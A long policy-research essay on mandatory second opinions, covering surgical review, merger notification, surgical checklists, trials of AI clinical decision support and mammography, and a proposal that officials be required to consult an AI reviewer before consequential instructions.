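Second doctors did not confirm 90 operations, but patients had 40 of them anyway, so the program's files show 50 operations avoided. The total number of operations fell by 150. It also fell by 50 in the comparison group, perhaps because a new drug made some operations unnecessary, so the best estimate of the program's effect is 150 − 50 = 100. Half of that effect comes from operations that surgeons never proposed, which the files don't record.

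Now suppose that surgeons learn to predict the second doctors' decisions perfectly. They propose only 850 operations, and the second doctors confirm every one. The insurer's files show no operations avoided and a bill for 850 consultations. An insurer that relied on these files would cancel the program, although patients are having the same number of operations as in the year when it seemed to work.

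Figures from the 1980s show how much the choice of comparison can change an estimate. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) examined the evidence on insurers that review hospital treatment in advance. At Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, members of the traditional plan spent 680 days in hospital per 1,000 people in 1983. By 1985 the figure was 520 for members whose plan had added a review program, an apparent reduction of 160 days. But it had also fallen to 600 for members without one, because hospital use was declining generally. Compared with that group, the reduction was 80 days. Even that estimate may be wrong, since the groups that chose the program could have differed from the rest.

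A comparison group can also make an effect look too small, because doctors treat patients from many insurers and may change their habits for all of them. The Institute of Medicine mentions a suggestion, not systematically tested, that once half to three-quarters of insured people were subject to review, the rest would benefit too, much as vaccination protects the unvaccinated. If this explained 20 of the 50 fewer operations in the invented comparison group, the program's true effect was 120 operations, not 100.

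None of these figures shows whether patients needed the operations that did not take place. Surgeons who expect an argument may stop proposing sound operations along with doubtful ones. The 1990 review of second-opinion studies criticized them for measuring outcomes too narrowly and lacking control groups, and both problems limit what can be concluded here.

### Mergers that firms had not dared to propose

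Some of the best evidence of an anticipatory effect comes from a duty that Congress partly removed. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires American firms to notify the federal antitrust agencies of a planned merger and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. The agencies can use that time to investigate the deal and challenge it. Smaller mergers are exempt, and in 2001 Congress abruptly raised the main threshold from $10 million to $50 million. The newly exempt mergers were subject to the same antitrust law as before, and the agencies could still challenge any they found out about.

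Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to find out what the duty had been deterring. He compared deals that firms no longer had to report with larger ones that they still had to report, from 1994 to 2011. Within each group he also compared mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to harm customers, with all other mergers. His estimate therefore takes the difference between two differences:

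- among newly exempt deals, the change in mergers between competitors minus the change in other mergers;
- among deals still subject to notification, the same subtraction.

The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all small deals after 2001, such as a recession. Subtracting the second result from the first removes the effect of anything that made mergers between competitors more common at every deal size.

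Notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Among those deals, mergers between competitors rose sharply after 2001, while the larger deals showed no such divergence. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year. Over ten years, the firms acquired in these extra mergers had combined sales of roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, depending on the method.

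Most of the duty's effect on small mergers seems to have been on deals that competing firms never attempted. The agencies' files before 2001 would not have shown this. The agencies seldom blocked a merger outright, partly because firms usually restructured a challenged deal instead of abandoning it.

The result held when Wollmann excluded deals worth more than $150 million, which might have been poor comparisons for small ones, and when he excluded software, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt mergers between competitors. He could not compare deals just under $50 million with deals just over it because there were too few. Firms tend to choose round prices, so 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, while only 31 were worth $50,000 to $250,000 more or less than that.

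The law forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, so Wollmann thought manipulation unlikely to affect his results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary of research by other economists, concludes that firms do manipulate deals to escape review. After these acquisitions, product prices rose and so did the share prices of the buyers' competitors, as one would expect if competition had weakened across the market. A threshold can therefore lead firms to evade review as well as provide a useful comparison.

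Firms can also hide a deal by saying less about it. About 60 percent of the mergers in the main commercial database have no published price, so the 2019 study had to leave them out. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) found that among these deals, too, mergers between competitors increased relative to other mergers after 2001. Deals without a published price also rose by nearly 50 percent relative to deals with one. Firms seem to have kept quiet when an announcement might alert the agencies, so the duty had been affecting the public record as well as the mergers.

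Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the 2019 study had not shown harm to competition. The objection was fair, since a merger between two small rivals can be harmless or even useful.

Wollmann later looked for harm in kidney dialysis, where patients need treatment several times a week and so depend on nearby clinics. *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, and firms had to report only around half of them. When a reported acquisition would have left a local market highly concentrated, the agency made the buyer give up the clinic in almost 90 percent of cases. For exempt acquisitions the figure was close to zero, even when one company would end up with every clinic in the area. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival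 rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64 percent.

He estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs. The benefits come from a model of how patients, clinics and the agency behave, and the costs exclude firms' compliance spending, so the ratio is less certain than the fall in survival. Dialysis may also be unusual because Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality and a merger can harm patients quickly. Economists who studied hospital mergers found no difference in average price increases between deals reported under the act and unreported deals.

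### Compliance on paper

The merger files understated what a duty did. Hospital records of a compulsory safety check may have overstated it.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items that a team goes through together in the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, the operation and whether they have taken certain precautions. Its designers wanted to improve communication, so the checklist works as a brief compulsory consultation among people already present.

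In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 after. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. Thousands of hospitals soon adopted the checklist, and England's health service began a national program within weeks.

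Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed.

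The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario, since the plausible range for the odds of death runs from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher. If the observed fall was real, it would amount to roughly 250 fewer deaths a year at the rate of surgery in the study, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the data rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths found in 2009.

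One explanation is that hospitals reported consultations that had not really taken place. After June 2010, they always reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations. A coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse, normally judged whether the team had completed it. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), the Harvard safety researcher Lucian Leape doubts such figures. A Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory found that teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Ontario did not require team training beforehand, though 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some educational program or other special effort.

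Comparing patients by how fully their teams completed the checklist is a poor test of whether it saves lives. The Dutch patients whose teams completed every item were much less likely to die than similar patients before the checklist was introduced, while the others were no better off. But teams may skip items when a patient is bleeding badly, and such patients die more often whether or not the checklist is completed. Surgeons who complete checklists may also be more careful in other ways.

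The kind of surgery also differed. About 61 percent of Ontario's operations required no hospital stay, and a fifth were eye operations, which are rarely fatal. But deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either (1.71 to 1.58 percent). The 2009 gains may also have come partly from the eight hospitals knowing that researchers were watching, since people often work better under observation. Deaths after surgery were also falling over time in many places, and a study with no comparison group cannot separate that trend from the checklist's effect.

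The later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. A randomized trial in two hospitals found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths, and critics noted that it excluded patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied.

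In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by more than a third during a national safety program that included the WHO surgical checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery over the same years. That comparison makes the Scottish data stronger evidence than the 2009 study, although the program included other safety measures.

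*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) presents both sides of the debate in the BMJ. David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed to South Carolina, where the checklist had no effect on deaths statewide, but hospitals that completed a voluntary training program did much better. They attributed the checklist's reputation to "selection bias". Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande replied that deaths had fallen 22 percent in those hospitals, that Ontario had measured results too soon, and that England's early mandate had produced excellent paperwork but inconsistent practice. They accepted that teams able to improve are most likely to use the checklist well.

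Haynes and Gawande's reply is plausible, but it is an argument for training and support, and it weakens the case for a mandate without them. The Ontario researchers also tried longer periods and got similar results. The checklist probably helps teams that take it seriously, but requiring everyone to use it seems to have produced a small benefit at most, even though compliance looked nearly perfect.

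### Designs that can answer the question

A good design must give a believable estimate of what would have happened without the duty, which the consultee's files do not contain. The five designs below do this in different ways.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an exemption threshold | Compares cases that become exempt with cases that stay covered | People may reshape cases to become exempt | Merger notification |
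| Staggered adoption | Places adopt the rule at different times, and those without it serve as the comparison | Places may adopt it because the problem is getting worse | Handgun waiting periods |
| Rule imposed from outside | A higher authority imposes the rule only on places that lacked it | Other new rules may arrive with it | The Brady Act |
| Random order of adoption | Every unit adopts the rule, and a lottery decides when | Units still waiting may change early | The checklist trial in two hospitals |
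| Random assignment of whole organizations | A lottery decides which hospitals or offices have the rule | It needs many organizations | The caesarean trial in 34 hospitals |

The lottery should usually select organizations rather than single decisions. Suppose an insurer sent a random half of the 900 proposed operations for a second opinion without telling surgeons which half. Every surgeon would expect a possible review, so the drop in proposals would affect both halves equally. Comparing the halves would show about 25 operations avoided in the reviewed half and miss the 50 that surgeons never proposed.

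A better trial would measure both effects. The insurer could tell some hospitals that it will review none of their proposals, others that it will review a tenth, and others half, and then randomly choose which cases to review. Comparing what surgeons propose at different hospitals would show the anticipatory effect, and comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases within a hospital would show the effect of the review itself.

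Researchers should count every case the rule covers, including those where people ignored it or complied only superficially, because the effect of a mandate includes the effect of poor compliance. They also need enough cases. Even 200,000 operations in Ontario, with about one death in every 145, were too few to distinguish a useful benefit from none.

### Which precedents researchers could still test

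Merger notification is the easiest duty to test again. Washington State has introduced a notification rule for all industries, and California and Colorado have since followed, so researchers can compare them with states that have not. Australia made its previously voluntary notification compulsory in 2026, but a comparison is harder to find there because the change covers the whole country.

Advance review of medical treatment is nearly as promising to study. Researchers can compare treatment in the six states of Medicare's WISeR test with treatment in similar states, if they track patients' health as well as spending. Choosing the states or counties by lottery would have been better. Hospitals could also run trials of tumor boards, for example by randomly choosing which regions sort out routine cases before the meeting. Handgun waiting periods can't be randomly assigned, but researchers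 can compare states because they adopt and repeal these laws at different times.

Researchers could apply Wollmann's method for studying mergers to environmental review. When an agency adds a type of project to its list of exclusions, they could compare the newly exempt projects with similar ones that still need a study. They would have to measure the actual environmental damage, which agencies seldom do after approval, and the results would appear slowly.

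China's waiting period for divorce took effect nationwide on one day, so no province can serve as a comparison. Even a study that followed every couple who applied would miss the couples whom the wait deterred from applying.

Armed forces could test legal advice in exercises by giving commanders the same simulated targets, some of them unlawful, and randomly choosing which commanders can consult a lawyer. Planting false orders in exercises would also show how often launch crews catch them, a measure of d that real records cannot provide. But a commander in an exercise faces no enemy and knows that nobody will die, so the results would apply only roughly to real operations.

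Nobody can test in this way whether two-person control has prevented a nuclear launch or whether the War Powers Resolution has prevented a war. The events are too rare, and nobody would agree to remove the rule from a random half of the missile force. Researchers will have to rely on near misses, drills and planning records instead.

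## Trials of artificial intelligence as the second opinion

Randomized trials of duties to consult are rare, but since 2021 researchers have run several in which an AI system reviews a case before a person's judgment takes effect. Most are in medicine. The two largest efforts are in Kenyan primary care, where a language model checks clinicians' records, and in Swedish breast screening, where software helps radiologists read X-rays.

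### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, and who often has no senior doctor to ask. In 2024 Penda gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that commented on a visit if they clicked a button. The officers used it in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit automatically.

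The new version, described by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model when an officer finishes typing in a main field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The answer comes back as a color. Green means no concern. Yellow means moderate concern, and the officer can choose whether to read the comment. Red means a serious concern, and the officer must view and acknowledge the alert before continuing, but the consultation is still advisory, so the officer may leave the decision as it is.

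Penda at first ran the check too late, when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to make the tool less sensitive, because officers began to ignore alerts that came too often.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics for a trial from January 30 to April 18, 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits in the study. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with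 it and 57 percent without it.

The doctors on the panel saw only the written record, which is the main weakness of this result. The tool prompts officers to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

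### What the rollout added

During the first month, when officers had training but little further encouragement, the tool had little effect. Treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could be due to chance. Officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same share as officers without it, for whom the tool recorded alerts in the background without showing them.

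Penda then campaigned for the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained it and coached others every week. Managers showed each officer how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20 percent, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. The campaign probably caused much of the drop, but Penda had also fixed delays in the alerts, so the two effects can't be separated.

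The tool also ran silently for the comparison group, which gave the researchers a record of what it would have objected to without the rule. Most studies of consultation lack such a record. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those who could not. This is an anticipatory effect, in which officers learned to avoid objections before the tool raised them, although some of it may be learning to fill in the fields that the tool looks for.

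The benefit to patients is less clear. Penda called patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60 percent of patients did not respond. How patients say they feel may also be a poor measure of benefit. Patients whose officers had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards, presumably because they had received the drugs they came for.

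Two of the patients whose cases Penda reviewed for safety died, one from each group, and the tool had raised red alerts about both. The first was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts. The second was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had the tool, but the alerts were not yet appearing reliably and it is unclear whether anyone saw them.

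OpenAI had an interest in a favorable result. It paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the records. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The raters did not know which group each record came from, which guards against bias in the ratings but not in the authors' choice of which results to measure and emphasize.

### The randomized trial that followed

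A more independent test began four days after the first study ended. PATH, a global health nonprofit, had announced it in March 2025, before the first results were out (PATH, 2025). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work with or without an almost identical version of the tool.

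The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group had an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

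The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Its result is compatible with that of the first study, in which about half of all visits contained a treatment error by the panel's standard, yet only about 4 percent of patients reached by phone were not feeling better. Most illnesses in primary care probably get better despite imperfect treatment, so even a large fall in errors might prevent few failures within two weeks. Some officers in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool during the first study.

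The officers' records improved again, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put this finding in its headline and the lack of a clear effect on patients beneath it. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had made her follow up a whoosh in an infant's heartbeat that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The benefit of finding such a defect would mostly appear long after the 14 days, and a few such cases would hardly change the average.

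The trial also provides a rare measurement of how often people follow a consultee's advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The compliance rate is therefore between 20 and 77 percent, depending on how one counts partial compliance. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

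This trial had no added incentives or enforcement, unlike the second part of the first study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Breast screening with two readers

Breast screening in much of Europe already has a compulsory second opinion. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In Germany, the two must read it independently, and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

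A second reader finds many cancers that the first one misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analyzed more than 250,000 Danish mammograms. The first reader caught 63.7 percent of cancers, and the two readers together caught 73.9 percent, with no more false alarms. But double reading requires two readings of every mammogram, nearly all of them from healthy women, and radiologists are scarce.

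The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could do part of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of mammograms in the AI group had a single human reader.

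Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44 percent fewer readings. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that these results come from the full trial and confirm a difference that was less certain in an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women.

Finding more cancers at screening is reassuring only if the number found afterwards does not rise. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screenings, which Swedish women have every one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

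| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20 percent or more in interval cancers. They estimated a 12 percent fall, with a plausible range from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard. The result does not show that AI support lowers the rate of interval cancers, and Jessie Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

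In MASAI, which had some 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. If the software had mainly caught tumors that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, these numbers should have been much closer. Most of the other 64 or so either would have shown up at a later screening, so finding them early may help, or would never have caused illness, so treating them would only do harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how many were of each kind.

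MASAI is good evidence that software can decide which cases need a second human opinion, at least for a narrow question that can be answered from thousands of past cases. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the software was an independent reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and a score above a set level sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and that the software alone was not clearly worse. All three readings together did better than the usual two.

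Researchers have also compared screening with and without AI in Denmark, Germany and South Korea, and found more cancers with AI in all three countries. They did not assign women at random, so other changes could account for part of the increase.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not defer to the software because they had not seen its answer. Most uses of AI advice lack this protection. Sánchez describes experiments in which mammogram readers became much less accurate when the software's suggestion was wrong, and false advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

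One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer first. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested this on 130 British adults with two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. One group worked alone and got 33 percent right. A second group could consult ChatGPT from the start and got 49 percent. The third group answered alone first and could then answer again with ChatGPT available. It got 38 percent right the first time and 67 percent the second. People in this group also asked ChatGPT roughly twice as many questions as the second group, perhaps because their first attempt had shown them what they did not understand.

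The result is promising but offers little evidence about bad advice, because the researchers arranged for ChatGPT to be right every time. The third group also saw each puzzle twice, which gave its members more time to think. The researchers excluded 17 people for inconsistent answers, for example about whether they had used ChatGPT. Most of them were probably in the two groups that had ChatGPT, which could have left those groups with more careful people than the first group.

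Pathologists seem to rely on AI advice whether it is good or bad. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' own estimates with those they made after seeing an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and they moved towards it whether this made their own estimate better or worse. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

Moving halfway is a reasonable policy if the AI is about as accurate as the doctor and makes different mistakes. But it means the doctors were not sorting good advice from bad, and the ability to do that is the main reason to prefer advice to a veto. If the AI were much less accurate than the doctor, moving halfway would make the doctor's decisions worse.

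Committing to an answer could also have the opposite drawback of making people unwilling to change it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), most of the 572 participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the rest served as advisers. Some of the deciders discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. Those who got advice stated a non-binding preference beforehand. They liked the AI's advice better than the human's, but neither changed how people split the money. Stating a preference may have fixed their choice, or they may have already known what they wanted, since the question had no correct answer.

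### Does a second AI help?

The evidence on adding a second AI opinion is much thinner. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a suitable experiment, in which people make a forecast, receive advice and then revise it. The advice comes from a company's AI, a personal AI, a human expert or both AIs, depending on the round, so the revisions can show how far people rely on each source. Reliance alone doesn't show whether a second AI helps, because people could trust two AIs more than one without becoming more accurate.

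Shared errors are as much a problem with two AI systems as with two doctors from the same school. Systems trained on much the same text may share many errors, and their agreement could make the decider too confident. Breast screening succeeded by pairing a human with a machine, and the Danish figures show that two humans also catch more than one does. Neither result shows what two similar AI systems would add.

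### Which of these consultations people could skip

The tests differ in whether the advice reached people automatically, and in what they could do with it.

| Test | How the advice arrived | What people could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Penda rollout (Korom and colleagues) | Automatically; officers had to acknowledge red alerts | Ignore it |
| Kenyan randomized trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Automatically | Ignore it |
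| MASAI (Gommers and colleagues) | Automatically, for every mammogram in the AI group | Radiologists read the image themselves, but the score set the number of readers |
| ScreenTrustCAD (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*) | Automatically, but hidden from the two radiologists | Overrule it, but only after a consensus meeting |
| Puzzles (Hussein Keke and colleagues) | On request | Ignore it; they could also skip the first answer |

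Advice that people have to request can go unused when it matters. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on the answer. That may have been sensible, because they also gave more correct answers in that condition and the advice could be wrong. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, however, doctors had access to good advice and did not use it well. Doctors with access to the model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it and 92 percent for the model alone.

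Because the advice is automatic, an officer at Penda cannot forget to ask for it but can still fail to act on it, as the unresolved alerts of the first month showed. None of the medical trials randomly assigned clinicians to either automatic advice or an optional button, so the effect of making advice compulsory remains unmeasured. The caesarean trial in Latin America, which required consultation with a human colleague, is still a closer test of a mandatory rule.

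The people in these trials were clinicians, radiologists or online volunteers, not ministers, commanders or company directors deciding whether to use power over others. The clinicians wanted the right diagnosis, which the AI was also meant to help them reach, and their cases were numerous and similar enough to compare. The trials are therefore relevant to error and ignorance but hardly at all to abuse. The closest examples of unwilling deciders are a small group of officers at Penda who left the most red alerts unresolved. Most of their colleagues improved under the coaching and rankings, but this group was getting worse again by the end of the study.

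## Designing a duty to consult an AI before consequential instructions

A duty to consult would require a minister, commander or company director to make the case for certain consequential instructions to an AI system, and to consider its answer, before subordinates carried them out. The decision-maker could normally still go ahead if the AI disagreed.

### Proposals and a partial example

The idea has few public advocates. Kurowski (2025) suggested in a personal blog post, *What about artificial intelligence being used for a second opinion*, that a rotating group of citizens should ask a rotating group of competing chatbots about every important government decision. He asked ChatGPT about the idea, which it linked to juries and to checks and balances, but it also mentioned "real dangers". A chatbot's praise for consulting chatbots is weak evidence, but rotation would make it harder for a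 government to pick an agreeable adviser.

China's courts come closest to having a duty to consult an AI. In 2022 Xu Jianfeng, who headed the information center of the Supreme People's Court, wrote that the "smart court" system reached the desk of every working judge. According to the EurAsian Times, judges had to consult the AI on each case and give written reasons if they rejected its recommendation. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reports the claim that the system had cut judges' workload by more than a third.

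These claims came from the official in charge of the system, and the court has since described AI's role more modestly. Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, quotes one of the court's judges as saying that AI only assists and humans must make the final decision. Use is still spreading, and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2025) reports that the court wanted every Chinese court to use AI tools by the end of 2025.

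The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that smart courts put uniformity and control ahead of judges' discretion. A Chinese law professor quoted by Chen warns of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". In this system, the duty falls on individual judges and helps their superiors supervise them. A duty to consult an AI that is meant to restrain the people at the top can therefore strengthen them instead.

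### Rules that make people check machines

Most existing rules on AI and decisions require a person to check the AI's output. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies someone by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those settings could lead to wrongful detention.

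The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for this class of high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawmakers chose a fixed date and rejected a plan to tie the start to the availability of technical standards. Public authorities may have until August 2, 2030 for systems already in use, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's note on the original proposal.

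The word "separately" is the most useful part of Article 14(5) for other duties, since it stops one checker from copying the other. But both checkers start from the machine's match, so they may both defer to it.

Two American proposals would also put people in charge of machines. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced in June 2026, that would keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. LawAI, a legal research group, has proposed requiring the president to get Congress's approval before using AI in designated areas of government. That requirement would bind the president, whereas a duty to consult tends to leave out the person at the top.

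### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules on when a model should stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model and the user to agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must pause for approval. The model should avoid irreversible side effects where it can. For example, if a user asks it to clear out an inbox, it should offer to archive old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation too often could train people to approve everything. The model may push back against a bad instruction, but the user makes the final decision. The model must not report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

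*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline a task rather than take more drastic action, and that it do so before starting, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should refuse it rather than stop halfway. Anthropic also wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

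These rules do not create a duty to consult. Nobody has to show the model the case, and a decision-maker who expects an objection can use another model or a person. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. Anthropic adds that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution, and a system built for a government could be one of them.

### The six parts with an AI as consultee

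The precedents suggest using a trigger that the decider cannot avoid by interpreting it narrowly, as presidents have done with the word "hostilities". A list of actions with numerical thresholds, such as dismissing more than 100 people, leaves less room for argument. AI review costs less than a panel of specialists, so the list can be longer, and software can add up small orders that together cross a threshold. But the software can check only the instructions that pass through it, so a commander could avoid review by giving an order by telephone. A longer list also produces more alerts, which people learn to ignore.

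The consultation requirement should apply to whoever carries out the instruction. If a payroll office may not process mass dismissals without a reference number from the AI review, it has to ask a minister for one just as it would ask a junior manager. This covers even a president, whom American nuclear rules leave out, because presidents need others to act. It fails if the president can dismiss those people until someone complies. It could also fail if AI systems replace them, which is why Anthropic worries about losing the "many hands" that carry out orders. Those systems would then also have to be blocked from acting without a reference number.

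#### Choosing and running the reviewer

A useful adviser makes different mistakes from the decision-maker and does not depend on the decision-maker's favor. An AI reviewer is also available at night and can run on a closed network, so few additional people need to learn a secret.

If a minister's staff drafted the case for an instruction with a chatbot, the same model will probably miss on review whatever it got wrong in the draft. The problem grows when many offices use one reviewer. Suppose ten ministries are about to make the same mistake, and each has a human adviser with a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the advisers err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten instead consult one model that has a 20 percent chance of missing it and gives everyone the same answer, the chance is 20 percent. Offices should declare which model helped with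 the draft, and the rule should exclude that model from the review. Other companies' models may still share some of its errors.

Deciders can also look for a reviewer that agrees with them. Thomson Reuters describes an executive who disliked one answer and found an AI that gave him the takeover strategy he wanted. He carried it out, and a court later reinstated the studio head he had fired. If each reviewer objects to a bad proposal 60 percent of the time, a decider who can try five independent reviewers and file only the most favorable answer has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that does not object (1 − 0.6⁵).

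An outside body, such as a national auditor, should choose the AI reviewer at random and keep a record of every answer it gives. The outside body cannot stop officials from rehearsing the case privately with a similar model. Rehearsal may lead them to fix mistakes, but it also shows them which facts to leave out when they consult the official reviewer.

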